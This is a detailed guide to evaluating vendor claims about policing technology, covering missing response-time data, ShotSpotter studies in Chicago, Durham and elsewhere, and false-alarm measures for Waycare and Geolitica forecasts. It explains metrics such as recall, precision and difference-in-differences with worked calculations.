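All of these calculations require an arrival time, which is often missing from the records. Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 6.5 million dispatched calls from 2017 to 2021 and found an arrival time for only 49.3%. The office had to abandon its plan to compare response times across the city because of these gaps (*OIG Finds Missing Data Prevents Accurate Assessment of Police Response Times*).

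Arrival times are missing mainly because officers are supposed to press a button when they arrive and often don't. The button is small, and it works only after the officer has entered the previous step. By contrast, the message announcing a new job covers almost the whole screen of the car's computer until someone acknowledges it, and 79.5% of calls had an acknowledgement time. Arrival times were present for 71% of the most urgent class of calls, in which police and fire crews call for help, but for only 38% of routine calls. This pattern runs against city agencies' suggestion that officers have more pressing things to do in an emergency. Dispatchers help to fill in arrival times for urgent calls, though a time they enter after a radio message may be late.

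An average of the recorded times therefore gives too much weight to urgent calls, which tend to get faster responses. Reporting each priority class separately corrects for this, but leaves a harder problem. Officers may be less likely to log an arrival when they are overstretched and running late. The Inspector General found no sign of bias by neighbourhood, but pointed out that nobody can check whether slow responses are missing more often, because that would require the missing arrival times.

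Analysts can at least test how much missing arrival times could matter. The economists Topper and Ferrazares (2024) did this in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, their study of ShotSpotter in Chicago, where about 45% of arrival times were missing. The share missing rose by 3.8 percentage points once the system was running, although the evidence for a real change was weak. They also tested whether dispatch times, which were complete, had changed differently for calls with and without an arrival time. They found almost no difference, which is reassuring, but the margin of error was more than a minute either way, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference.

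A simpler check needs only division. Suppose that arrival times are missing for 40% of calls both before and after a product goes live, and the recorded average falls from 10 minutes to 9. Suppose also that before the launch, the unrecorded calls were as fast as the recorded ones. The improvement disappears if the unrecorded calls afterwards averaged 11.5 minutes:

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 11.5 = 10

If 40% of calls have no recorded arrival time, those calls would have to be only 2.5 minutes slower on average than the recorded ones to cancel a claimed gain of one minute (1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5). If 10% have no recorded time, they would have to be ten minutes slower, which is much less plausible. An agency can also look for the missing times of a random sample of these calls in vehicle GPS logs or body-camera footage.

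Better recording can distort a before-and-after comparison. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD 911 Response Time Data Collection and Reporting Follow up* (2026) found arrival times for 59.6% of calls in 2025, up from 49.0% in 2022 but well short of the 80% target the city had agreed to. A new dispatch system, planned for autumn 2026, is meant to log arrivals automatically. In July the police were still deciding how close an officer must be to count as on the scene. With a wide radius, the system would record an arrival while the car was still moving, and a product launched in the same month as the system could appear to have shortened response times.

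A new system can also make response-time records worse, as may have happened in Oakland. The city's data for 2023 and 2024 were so incomplete that the Oakland City Auditor relied on 2022 data instead. The auditor named a cyberattack in February 2023 and the switch to new dispatch software in July 2024 as possible causes. A vendor that compared Oakland's response times in 2022 and 2024 would be using a fairly complete set of calls for the first year and an incomplete set for the second.

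### What to request

The agency should export one row per incident, linked to one row for each unit sent, for the whole period before and after the product went live and for areas with and without it. The export should contain:

- the incident number, and the numbers of any duplicate records
- the source of the report, such as a 911 call, an officer or a detector alert
- the estimated time of the event and the time of any alert
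- the times at which the call came in, a call taker answered it and the record opened
- for each unit, the times of assignment, departure, arrival and clearance, to the second
- who or what entered each time: the officer, the dispatcher or GPS
- the type of each unit, with drones marked separately
- the initial and final call type and priority, and the time of every change
- the location, police district and outcome, including cancellations
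- the number of officers on duty in each district and shift

It should also supply the dates of any changes to the dispatch software, the priority rules or the definition of arrival.

From the vendor, a buyer should demand these tables, with the code or spreadsheet that produced them:

- a count of all incidents in the export, followed by the number removed by each exclusion and the number left in the advertised figure
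- for each priority class, period and area, the number of calls and the mean, median and 90th percentile of call-to-dispatch and call-to-arrival time
- for a detector, the same statistics measured from the estimated time of the event
- the percentage of arrival times missing in each of those groups
- the overall average with the mix of calls held at its level before the product went live
- the main result recalculated with and without reclassified calls, extreme values and calls that only a drone attended

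## What independent studies of response time have found

A gunshot detector can bring police to gunfire sooner but make other 911 callers wait longer, because the same officers respond to both alerts and calls. Vendors advertise the faster response to gunfire, which researchers have measured in several US cities. In Chicago, researchers have also measured the longer waits for other callers.

### Response to the system's own alerts

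SoundThinking's claim that ShotSpotter alerts arrive 93 seconds before the first 911 call comes from a study in Kansas City, Missouri. Piza, Hatten and colleagues (2023), in *Gunshot Detection Technology Time Savings and Spatial Precision*, matched alerts from September 2012 to May 2017 with 911 calls about the same gunfire. Of 6,967 alerts, 2,946 (42%) had a matching call, and those alerts came a median of 93 seconds before the call. The mean was 125 seconds, although Piza (2024), in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, called the 93 seconds an average.

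Piza and colleagues did not measure how much sooner officers arrived. SoundThinking says the lead "shaved off nearly 12% of overall police response", but the researchers calculated their 12% from a much longer journey. They added the median police response (223 seconds), the median ambulance response (78 seconds) and the average drive from the area to a trauma centre (480 seconds):

93 ÷ (223 + 78 + 480) = 11.9%

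The result is a share of the time it takes to get a gunshot victim to hospital, and it assumes that no later step cancels out the sensors' lead over phone calls. That lead was also shorter when neighbours had more reason to phone quickly. It fell by about nine seconds when the sensors detected several shots, and by about three seconds with each year of the study.

In *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, Cook and Soliman (2024) measured police response times in Durham, North Carolina. The city tried the system in a three-square-mile area for 12 months from December 2022. On the day the sensors went live, the police also raised the priority of gunshot reports across the whole city, which would probably have shortened response times anyway. To separate the effects of the two changes, Cook and Soliman used the rest of the city as a comparison. This is a simple form of difference-in-differences,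 which subtracts the change in places without the system from the change over the same period in places that got it.

| Median time from report to first arrival | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot area | 462 seconds | 332 seconds | −130 seconds |
| Rest of the city | 604 seconds | 548 seconds | −56 seconds |
| Difference | | | −74 seconds |

Response times in the pilot area fell by 130 seconds, or 28%, after ShotSpotter was introduced, but this before-and-after comparison overstates the gain because response times also fell in the rest of the city. Subtracting that drop leaves a gain of 74 seconds (1.2 minutes), which is 18% of the 406 seconds Cook and Soliman would have expected without the system. The slowest responses improved more, with the 90th percentile falling by about 3.6 minutes more in the pilot area than in the rest of the city.

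To compare similar incidents, Cook and Soliman left out gunfire that only the sensors had reported. Of the remaining incidents in the pilot area, only 34% had an alert as well as a call. An alert could not have helped with the others, so they conclude that the 74-second figure understates the benefit where there was an alert. But if the 74 seconds were a mean, officers would have needed to arrive an average of 3.6 minutes sooner at those incidents to produce it (74 ÷ 0.34 = 218 seconds). The calculation is not exact for medians, but a gain that large raises the possibility that something else also changed in the pilot area, such as the number of patrols. For incidents that residents had phoned in, the faster arrivals brought no detectable increase in arrests, evidence or witness interviews.

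*Firearm Shootings and the Police Response* (2024) found that police in Denver, Milwaukee and Richmond, California, generally responded faster to alerts than to 911 calls about shots. Most of the time was saved before a dispatcher assigned an officer, and little was saved on the drive. According to SoundThinking's summary of the results, officers in Denver arrived 14.4% faster for alerts than for calls about a shooting, and 25.7% faster than for calls about shots fired. The summary gives a figure of about 15% for Richmond and describes Milwaukee's results as mixed.

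*Implementing Gunshot Detection Technology* (La Vigne, Thompson and colleagues, 2019), a guide covering the same cities, mentions that all three departments gave alerts top priority. If some 911 calls about gunfire had a lower priority, part of the gain came from the priority rule, which a city can change without buying sensors. An agency should therefore compare alerts only with calls of the same priority.

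Gunshot detection may also change how often residents call 911 about gunfire. In Detroit, researchers from Michigan State University, the University of Michigan-Dearborn and other institutions estimated that ShotSpotter reduced weekly 911 calls about gunshots by 42.1%, according to a critical briefing from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026). If residents stop calling because they expect the sensors to detect the gunfire, some alerts merely replace calls. In Durham, calls about gunshots fell by 11.8% in the pilot area and 2.1% elsewhere, but Cook and Soliman could not tell whether residents had become less willing to call or there had been less gunfire to report. A fall in calls also complicates comparisons between alerts and calls, because the gunfire people still report may differ from the gunfire they no longer report.

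#### Two figures for Chicago

In Chicago, the gain in response time depends heavily on the comparison. SoundThinking cites police data from 2019 to 2024 in which officers responded about 2.4 minutes faster to gunfire reported only by ShotSpotter than to gunfire reported only by a 911 call. But South Side Weekly, a local newspaper, describes a study in which officers reached non-fatal shootings and shots-fired incidents only about ten seconds faster after an alert than after a call, and reached fatal shootings more than three seconds slower.

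Neither figure is very reliable. SoundThinking's figure compares two sets of incidents that may differ in many ways, including location, time of day and whether anybody was hurt. Both figures also depend on officers logging their own arrivals. Piza, who co-wrote the study with the ten-second result, told the newspaper that officers in other cities often mark themselves as on the scene before they reach a shooting, so that they can give the shooting their full attention.

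The difference also matters for an estimate SoundThinking cites from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, that ShotSpotter saves about 85 gunshot victims a year in the city, mainly by getting help to them faster. The Crime Lab compared shootings near the boundaries between districts with and without the system and found a fatality rate about four percentage points lower where it was in use. That gap, applied to the 2,124 shootings in the covered areas in 2023, gives the figure of 85. The company's article states the estimate without qualification, but its appendix gives it only a "roughly 3-in-4 chance" of being right.

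Arriving ten seconds sooner could hardly save that many people. Most of those saved would have to be victims nobody had called 911 about, and such victims may be rare. In Durham, residents called 911 about 50 of the 52 incidents in which someone was shot. Piza and colleagues also describe a study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey. Police and ambulances responded faster after alerts, but death rates did not differ significantly.

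### The effect on other emergency calls

In Denver, Milwaukee and Richmond, the number of shooting notifications doubled after the system was installed, and the staff time spent on them rose two- to threefold. In St. Louis, researchers at first reported faster responses to shots-fired calls, but their later evaluation found no significant difference. Shots-fired incidents had risen by 80%, and Piza and colleagues suggest that the extra work may have cancelled out the time saved.

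Officers searching a street for shell casings can't answer a call about a burglary or a beating. Topper and Ferrazares tested whether responding to ShotSpotter alerts slowed the police response to other emergencies in Chicago. The city introduced ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Because the rollout was staggered, the researchers could compare response times before and after each district received the system, and against the ten districts that never did. They used dispatch records from 2016 to 2022 and excluded the alerts themselves, which left 3.58 million Priority 1 calls from the public. They controlled for district, date, hour of the day and type of call.

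| Priority 1 calls from the public | Average | Change with ShotSpotter |
|---|---|---|
| Call-to-dispatch time | 4.7 minutes | 64 seconds longer (23%) |
| Call-to-arrival time | 12.8 minutes | 103 seconds longer (13%) |
| Calls that led to an arrest | 2.5% | 0.23 percentage points lower (9%) |

These figures come from the August 2024 draft. In the journal version, published online in July 2026, Topper and Ferrazares report that dispatch was 22% slower, arrival was 13% later and an arrest was 9% less likely. They now say that the results concern calls unrelated to gunfire. In the draft, they describe the delay in arrival as about two minutes, but 103 seconds is about 1.7 minutes.

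The dispatch result is the stronger of the two because the records contain every dispatch time but are missing about 45% of arrival times. The dispatch result still has a wide margin of error, as the draft's standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 20 to 108 seconds.

#### Did the alerts cause the delay?

If alerts slow other calls by tying up officers, the delay should be longest when officers are scarce and alerts are common. Topper and Ferrazares found this pattern. With ShotSpotter, dispatch took 85 seconds longer when a district had fewer officer-hours than usual and 35 seconds longer when it had more. Officers arrived nearly three minutes later on the 3pm to 11pm shift, but almost no later between 7am and 3pm, when alerts were least frequent. Once a district had the system, each additional alert in a day was associated with dispatch about six seconds later and arrival about eight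 seconds later.

Police also arrived 69 seconds later at emergency medical calls. Ambulance crews in Chicago may have to wait for police before entering a dangerous scene, so a police delay can also delay treatment.

Chicago was also opening local analysis centres equipped with HunchLab's crime forecasts, on average about ten weeks before ShotSpotter started in the same district. Allowing for these centres raised the estimated dispatch delay slightly, to 75 seconds. The centres were associated with faster dispatch, so they are unlikely to explain why dispatch slowed. A more serious weakness is that the estimates become imprecise without the ten districts that never had sensors, although they still point towards longer delays. The finding therefore depends on those districts being a good guide to what would have happened in the other 12 without ShotSpotter.

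#### How many officer-hours the alerts took

The draft also estimates how much police time the alerts used. Chicago had about 70 a day once all 12 districts were covered. Officers spent an average of 20 minutes at the scene, and the department sent an average of 3.35 officers to each one:

70 × 20 × 3.35 = 4,690 minutes, or 78 hours a day

Topper and Ferrazares give 75 hours, perhaps because they rounded one of the inputs. If only one officer had gone to each alert, the total would have been 23 hours. The number of officers comes from 2019–2023 records because the city had not kept that information for the whole study period. The 20 minutes does not include driving time.

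The draft gives an average of about 1,278 officer-hours per district per day, or some 15,300 across 12 districts, so the 78 hours spent on alerts were only about half of 1% of the total. Such a small share could lengthen dispatch times by more than a fifth partly because a caller's wait depends on who is free at that moment. If a district has two cars available late on a Saturday night and an alert takes both, the next caller has to wait, however many officers worked that day. Alerts also cluster in the evening and at night, when free cars may already be scarce.

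The alerts may not fully explain the increase. A district with the system had about six alerts a day. If each added six seconds to the average dispatch time, together they would add about 37 seconds, little more than half of the 64 seconds in the main estimate. The margins of error are wide enough to allow for this gap. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

The same caution applies to the draft's estimate that Chicago would need 36% more officers to eliminate the delay in arrivals. Topper and Ferrazares based it on how response times varied with the number of officers on duty. If commanders schedule more officers for days they expect to be busy, that comparison understates how much each extra officer helps, and the 36% estimate is too high.

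#### Weighing the two effects

A small delay spread over many calls can outweigh a larger gain on a few alerts. The Chicago study covers about 64 calls per district per day, or 770 across 12 districts. If police reached each one 103 seconds later, callers waited a combined 22 hours longer every day. If SoundThinking's figure of 2.4 minutes saved per alert is right and applies to all 70 daily alerts, the saving is 2.8 hours a day.

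This calculation counts every minute equally, but a minute matters far more to someone who is bleeding than to someone reporting a suspicious person, and Chicago gives both calls the same priority. The total also leaves out the main argument for gunshot detection, which is that police learn of shootings they would otherwise never have heard about. Even so, a council that sees only the 2.4-minute figure is missing most of the effect on waiting times.

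Chicago's result may not apply to every city. In 12 Chicago districts, 70 alerts a day raised urgent dispatches by about 9%. Durham had 2.3 alerts a day that no caller had reported, which raised the city's Priority 2 calls by only about 2%. Cook and Soliman considered any delay to other calls there "likely to be small", though they did not measure it. They wrote of the Chicago study, "We do not endorse their findings", without explaining why. VerBruggen (2025), in a review for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, rejects many common complaints about ShotSpotter but concludes that the trade-off depends on whether a department has enough people to respond to the alerts.

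### The dispute over Chicago after the switch-off

Chicago ended its contract in September 2024 and turned off the sensors. If alerts had been slowing the response to other calls, response times should then have improved more in the areas that lost the system. In May 2026 a University of Chicago group reported that they had. According to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, the average response time for Priority 1 calls unrelated to gunshots fell by 4.2 minutes in police beats that used to have sensors. (A beat is a small patrol area within a district.)

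That figure compares the six months before the shutdown with the six months after. It is a before-and-after change, and response times also improved where there had never been any sensors. The project describes the improvement in the former sensor beats as "roughly twice" that in the others. SoundThinking, working from the project's data, puts the two at 4.22 and 2.04 minutes. The project also published a second version, which compares the first nine months of 2024 with the first nine months of 2025. Subtracting the change in the other beats gives a very different result from the headline:

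| Periods compared | Improvement in former sensor beats | Improvement in other beats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.22 minutes | 2.04 minutes | 2.18 minutes |
| January–September, 2024 and 2025 | 2.36 minutes | 1.10 minutes | 1.26 minutes |

Nearly half of the 4.2-minute change therefore occurred everywhere. The 1.26-minute estimate is better because it compares the same months of the year. It may be slightly too low, since the sensors were already off for part of September 2024.

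SoundThinking's reply is aimed mainly at the first version. Some of its objections also apply to the second.

SoundThinking points out that the six months before the shutdown were mostly spring and summer, while the six months after were mostly autumn and winter. This is a valid objection to both the 4.2-minute and the 2.18-minute figures. The company's monthly figures show that the former sensor beats were 1.8 minutes slower than the others in June 2024 but level with them by July and August. This relative improvement began two months before the shutdown, earlier than any effect of it should appear. The former sensor beats did not become more than two minutes faster than the others until December.

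Comparing the same months removes most of this problem. SoundThinking says an honest year-on-year comparison "would have shown a near-zero effect", but it gives no figures for one and doesn't mention the 2.36 and 1.10 minutes the project had published. It may have had other months in mind, as it suggests comparing the winter after the shutdown with the winter before, which anyone with the dispatch records could do.

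**Excluded gunshot calls.** SoundThinking argues that the gunshot calls the project left out are the ones the shutdown affected most. This objection applies equally to both versions. Leaving those calls out makes sense for finding out whether other callers got help sooner, and Topper and Ferrazares did so in one of their checks. But the 1.26-minute figure doesn't show whether the city as a whole was better off, because an analyst would have to include gunshot calls and also count the gunfire that police no longer hear about.

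Chicago put the sensors where there was most gunfire, and SoundThinking says the other beats are too different to serve as a comparison. This is still a problem in the year-on-year version. The two groups can have different response times, but difference-in-differences assumes that those times would have changed by the same amount if the sensors had stayed on. Crime was falling in Chicago at the time, and a fall in crime might free more officers in the busiest beats. The project reports 11.3% less violent crime and 32.1% fewer homicides in the former sensor beats.

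Slower areas may also have more room to improve, but this probably explains little of the gap. If the other beats started at 12 minutes, close to the citywide average in Topper and Ferrazares's data, their improvement of 1.10 minutes was about 9%. Even if the former sensor beats started 1.8 minutes slower, a 9% improvement would be only about 1.3 minutes, compared with the 2.36 minutes the project reports.

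The best check would be to calculate the same difference for earlier years, such as 2022 to 2023, when the sensors stayed on throughout. If the sensor beats were already improving by a minute more than the others, the shutdown was not the cause. SoundThinking proposes comparing the former sensor beats with themselves a year earlier. That would give an improvement of 2.36 minutes, nearly twice the 1.26, and would again include the citywide trend that the company had objected to.

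SoundThinking is right that the project gives no margin of error, so readers cannot tell how easily chance could have produced a difference of 1.26 minutes. Neither side mentions that Chicago's officers were recording more of their arrivals by 2025 than they had a few years earlier. If recording improved more in one group of beats than in the other, the averages could have diverged even if no one arrived sooner.

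The year-on-year result of 1.26 minutes (76 seconds) is weak evidence on its own, but Topper and Ferrazares lend it some support. They studied the installation of the sensors rather than their removal, and estimated that ShotSpotter delayed police arrivals by 103 seconds. Their 95% range, roughly 47 to 160 seconds, includes the year-on-year result.

#### Applying the same tests to the vendor's figures

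In the same reply, SoundThinking lists six studies as evidence that ShotSpotter speeds up police response. Its objections to the University of Chicago project are worth checking against those studies too.

Only the Durham figure subtracts the change in a comparison area. Most of the others compare alerts with 911 calls, and those two groups differ. In Winston-Salem, for example, dispatch took 1.5 minutes for alerts and 2.6 minutes for reports from residents. That gap could reflect the type of incident or its priority as well as the speed of the technology. The 2.4-minute figure from Chicago's police data has the same weakness and excludes every incident that produced both an alert and a call. SoundThinking gives no margin of error for any of these figures.

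The list also omits the work of Topper and Ferrazares, whose draft had been public for almost two years, and the later St. Louis evaluation that found no significant difference. All six figures SoundThinking quotes concern the response to gunfire, so a city cannot use them to work out how much longer other callers waited.

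## Counting false alarms and deployments that find nothing

Alarms that send officers to places where nothing has happened add to the delay for other calls. Vendors' figures for these false alarms are hard to compare because "accuracy", "false positive rate" and "false alarm rate" are different fractions, and the same system can score well on one and badly on another.

### Four possible outcomes

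The invented county from earlier has 20 crashes a week, and the software flags the right road and hour for ten of them. The software divides the week into 2,000 slots, each covering one stretch of road for one block of time. The 20 crashes fall in 20 different slots, and the software raises 100 alarms.

| | Crash | No crash |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10 | 90 |
| No alarm | 10 | 1,890 |

Recall is the share of real events that the system flagged in advance, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. Precision is the share of alarms followed by a real event, 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of alarms with no matching event, which is one minus precision, or 90%.

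The seller could quote two figures from the same table that look better. Accuracy, the share of all slots forecast correctly, is 95% (1,900 out of 2,000). But software that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate (1,980 out of 2,000) without predicting a single crash. The textbook false positive rate, the share of quiet slots wrongly flagged, is only 4.5% (90 out of 1,980) because nearly every slot is quiet. A buyer who hears "4.5% false positives" may expect about one trip in 22 to be wasted, but nine out of ten would find no crash.

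### The alarm threshold

Forecasting software typically gives each slot a risk score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose the county's vendor raises the threshold so that the software produces 20 alarms a week, four of them correct. False alarms drop from 90 to 16, which the vendor could advertise as an 82% cut. But missed crashes rise from 10 to 16, and the forecasts are no better. The vendor therefore needs to report the false alarm rate together with the recall at the same threshold and the number of alarms, since software that flags every slot has a recall of 100%.

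The best threshold depends on what the agency does with an alarm. Lighting a message sign costs much less than parking a police car by the road for three hours, so an agency can put up with more false alarms if it only lights signs. Waycare's crash-prediction system used a threshold of 83% predicted risk in its Las Vegas pilot. Users could not change the threshold on the company's platform, according to a study for the Florida Department of Transportation.

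### Florida's test of Waycare

That study, by Wang and colleagues, included an offline test, in which nobody acted on the forecasts and the researchers compared them with what then happened. They chose 8.5 miles of Interstate 95 and three miles of East Sunrise Boulevard, an arterial (a main city road). Waycare calibrated its model on traffic and crash records from 2015 to 2019. The researchers then gave the model data from January, February and July 2020, which Waycare had not used in the calibration.

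For each road segment, the model used nine hours of traffic and crash data to forecast whether a crash would happen in the next three hours. The test covered four periods a day: 6–9am, noon–3pm, 3–6pm and 9pm–midnight. An alarm counted as correct if a crash happened anywhere on the segment during those three hours.

| | I-95 | East Sunrise Boulevard |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts tested | 1,229 | 1,456 |
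| Periods with a crash | 112 | 81 |
| Alarms | 162 | 129 |
| Alarms followed by a crash | 28 | 9 |
| Recall | 25% | 11% |
| False alarm rate | 83% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 9% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 87% |
| Accuracy if the model had never raised an alarm | 91% | 94% |

The model did worse on the boulevard, where it caught fewer crashes and a larger share of its alarms were false. Its accuracy and false positive rate look better there only because crashes were rarer. Wang and colleagues gave accuracy little weight for this reason.

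An agency planning patrols may find alarms per 100 crashes easier to use. On I-95, the model raised 145 alarms for every 100 periods with a crash (162 ÷ 112). Of these alarms, 25 were correct and 120 were false, so 75 of the 100 crash periods had no warning. On the boulevard, it raised 159 alarms per 100 crash periods, and 11 were correct. A reader who has only the published percentages can estimate the alarm totals by dividing recall by precision, which gives about 147 and 157 because the percentages are rounded. These figures assume that alarms and crashes continue at the rates in the test, and they count a period with two crashes only once.

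The results varied greatly by time of day. On I-95 between 3pm and 6pm, the model flagged 28 of the 47 periods with a crash, a recall of 60%. At the other three times of day combined, it raised two alarms, both false, and missed all 65 periods with a crash. On the boulevard, recall was 20% in the early afternoon, 11% in the late afternoon and zero in the morning and at night.

People are most likely to quote the 60% figure. A one-page summary that the Florida Department of Transportation published in July 2021 includes it but leaves out the 25% figure and both false alarm rates. Waycare's own evaluation, based on samples from 2015–2019, found that the model could predict 54% of crashes on I-95. Wang and colleagues describe their afternoon results as close to that, but Waycare's figure did not distinguish between times of day, so the 25% figure is the fairer comparison.

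In the I-95 test, only 1,229 of 2,912 forecasts finished, and the rest stayed "in progress" indefinitely. The researchers suspected a software fault and considered the sample large enough. However, the 25% covers only the periods for which a forecast arrived, so an agency with the same fault in live use would have had warning of an even smaller share of its crashes.

#### Would flagging every afternoon do as well?

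Of the 162 alarms on I-95, 160 came in the late afternoon, so the model may have learned little more than that rush hour is dangerous. An agency could act on that without buying software. Flagging every segment every afternoon would have produced 361 alarms and caught 47 of the 112 crash periods, a recall of 42% compared with Waycare's 25%. Of those alarms, 87% would have been false, compared with 83% of Waycare's.

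The simple rule needs more than twice as many deployments, though. An agency that can cover fewer than half of the flagged periods has to choose among them, and the software is worth having if it picks periods better than chance. As a rough check based on the published counts, the last column below shows how many crash periods the same number of alarms would have caught, on average, if someone had placed them at random among that season's afternoons.

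| I-95, 3–6pm | Periods tested | With a crash | Flagged | Crash periods caught | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February 2020 | 153 | 25 | 94 | 16 | 15 |
| July 2020 | 208 | 22 | 66 | 12 | 7 |

In January and February the model flagged 61% of afternoon periods and caught 64% of those with a crash, about what random alarms would have achieved. In July it flagged only 32% and caught 55%. Random alarms would do that well about 2% of the time, so the July result is some evidence of skill. The model therefore seems to have performed better in July, when it raised alarms about half as often and placed them more accurately. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the pandemic may have hurt its performance, because its afternoon recall fell from 64% to 55%.

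The July gain amounts to five crash periods. Sending patrols to the segments with the worst crash records might have gained as much, but a buyer would need the counts for each segment to find out. On the boulevard, the model shows no sign of skill, since it caught nine crash periods and the same number of alarms placed at random within each time period would have caught about ten.

#### Explanations for the false alarms

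Wang and colleagues offer two reasons why so many alarms had no matching crash. Drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, so some alarms may have been correct. Others may have marked dangerous conditions that led to near misses, where a warning would still have been useful.

Neither explanation can be tested with crash reports, but the effect of the first is easy to estimate. Waycare told the researchers that, according to vehicle data, its model typically predicts 20–30% more crashes than the records contain. Adding 30% to the 28 correct alarms on I-95 makes 36, which lowers the false alarm rate from 83% to 78%. Near misses could account for more of the false alarms, but any allowance for them should also apply to the simple rule, because near misses are presumably common in rush hour too.

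To account for the false alarm rate, the researchers suggested lighting message signs for every alarm but keeping a police car in place for the full three hours only if the segment had had a crash in the previous nine hours. Otherwise, the police could shorten the visit or skip it.

The model may have changed since 2020, so a buyer should ask Rekor, which now owns Waycare, for the same four counts, broken down by time of day, from a test on 2025 or 2026 data.

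### Geolitica's predictions in Plainfield

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) describes a similar test of place-based predictive policing. The Markup, a US news outlet that investigates technology, compared predictions by Geolitica (formerly PredPol) for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the city's crime reports from 25 February to 18 December 2018. A police department there had bought the predictions but hardly used them.

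Geolitica made 23,760 predictions in that time, exactly 80 a day. Each specified a type of crime, a box of about 500 by 500 feet and a police shift of more than 11 hours. The Markup left out 129 predictions because an officer had visited the box during the shift and might have deterred a crime. It counted each of the remaining 23,631 as a match if a report of the predicted type of crime fell within the box and shift. It enlarged the boxes to 600 by 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which favored the software.

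Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime, a success rate of under 0.5%.

| | Predictions | Success rate | Reported crimes | Crimes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

Geolitica did not answer The Markup's questions or respond to its draft methodology. SoundThinking, which took over Geolitica's customers, said it had not bought the source code for the prediction model.

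The low success rate is mostly due to the number of predictions. Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types. Even if Geolitica had predicted every one of them, with one matching prediction each, only 1.4% of its predictions would have been right. Issuing 80 predictions a day in a city with about one such crime a day guaranteed a false alarm rate of more than 98%.

The recall of 10% is more informative, but it also needs a comparison. The Markup describes the software as slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", though a rough calculation suggests it did better than that for some crimes. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 465 of the enlarged boxes. On average, about nine of these, or 2% of the city, were flagged for robbery or assault at any moment. If crimes were spread evenly, about three of the 139 crimes would have fallen in flagged boxes,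 but 20 did. For burglary, the same calculation gives an expected four, and the actual number was eight.

Because crimes cluster, though, it is easy to do better than picking locations at random, and a buyer would need to see the software compared with a map of last year's robberies or with officers' own knowledge. Elgin, Illinois, used the software and later dropped it. Its police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed they could make similar predictions themselves.

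Patrolling the flagged boxes might be useful even if few of the predictions are correct. If a street corner has one robbery a month, a forecast of robbery there on any particular 12-hour shift would be wrong about 98% of the time, but officers might still prevent some robberies by visiting regularly. The Plainfield data can't show whether patrols would help, because the police almost never went to the flagged boxes.

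The data do set an upper limit on the benefit. If officers had stood in every flagged box for the whole of every shift and prevented every predicted crime there, they would have stopped 34 of the 336. They could have prevented more only if their presence also deterred crime outside the boxes or after they left. A pointless visit can do harm as well as waste time. David Weisburd, a criminologist who reviewed an early paper by two of Geolitica's founders, told The Markup that "if you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there".

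### Alarms that prevent the event

When an agency acts on its forecasts, a deployment that prevents a crash goes into the records as a false alarm. The Florida test avoided this problem because nobody acted on the alarms. The Plainfield test largely avoided it too, since The Markup could remove the few boxes that officers had visited.

Vendors can explain away almost any number of false alarms by saying that patrols prevented the predicted crashes, so it helps to calculate how many false alarms this could account for. Suppose that 17 out of 100 alarms would be followed by a crash if nobody acted, as on I-95, and that patrols prevent one in five of those crashes. The patrols then prevent about three crashes, and the false alarm rate rises from 83% to 86%. For deterrence to explain all of an 83% false alarm rate, every alarm would have to be correct and patrols would have to prevent 83% of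 the crashes.

Patrols can also make a forecast look more accurate, because an officer in a flagged box may notice offences that nobody would have reported. The Markup ran its analysis with and without the visited boxes and found little difference, but officers made too few visits in Plainfield for either effect to show. In a city that uses its forecasts heavily, live records can't show how accurate the forecasts are, so the agency would have to leave some unused and measure accuracy on those.

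### Gunshot alerts that nobody can confirm

With gunshot detection, officers often cannot tell whether there was any gunfire. SoundThinking can therefore advertise its ShotSpotter system as 97% accurate while city auditors find that about nine in ten alerts lead to no evidence of a shooting.

The company's figure comes from its own records, which a consultancy checked at its request. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) gives an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, when the company sent 270,367 alerts. Customers reported that 0.36% of these alerts were not gunfire. SoundThinking calls this its false positive rate and rounds it up to 0.5% in its claim. The rate appears to be a share of alerts, which would make it a false alarm rate in the sense used above.

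In *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the city's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them, and 4,556 of those (10.9%) indicated evidence of a gun crime. That is 9.1% of all alerts.

Auditors in New York had more detailed categories to work with. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight…* (2024), police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023:

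| Police finding | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed: no evidence either way | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

In the other months that the auditors sampled, the confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20%.

#### How both figures can be correct

Edgeworth counted an alert as correct unless a customer reported an error and SoundThinking's own review agreed. The auditors counted an alert as confirmed only if police found supporting evidence, such as shell casings, video, a victim, a witness or a 911 call about a shooting. If officers find no evidence and the customer doesn't report an error, the alert is therefore correct by Edgeworth's method but unconfirmed by the auditors'.

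In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking rightly objects to critics who treat every unconfirmed alert as false. Someone may have picked up the casings, witnesses may have left or refused to talk, and officers may have had little time to search. New York's police say that their records show only the first finding at the scene and that later evidence may confirm more shootings, but they don't track how often this happens.

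SoundThinking argues that an alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire because it comes with a recording, a time and a location. A recording can be evidence if someone independent listens to it. But the company's reviewers have already classified the sound as gunfire, so counting their decision as proof that they were right is circular.

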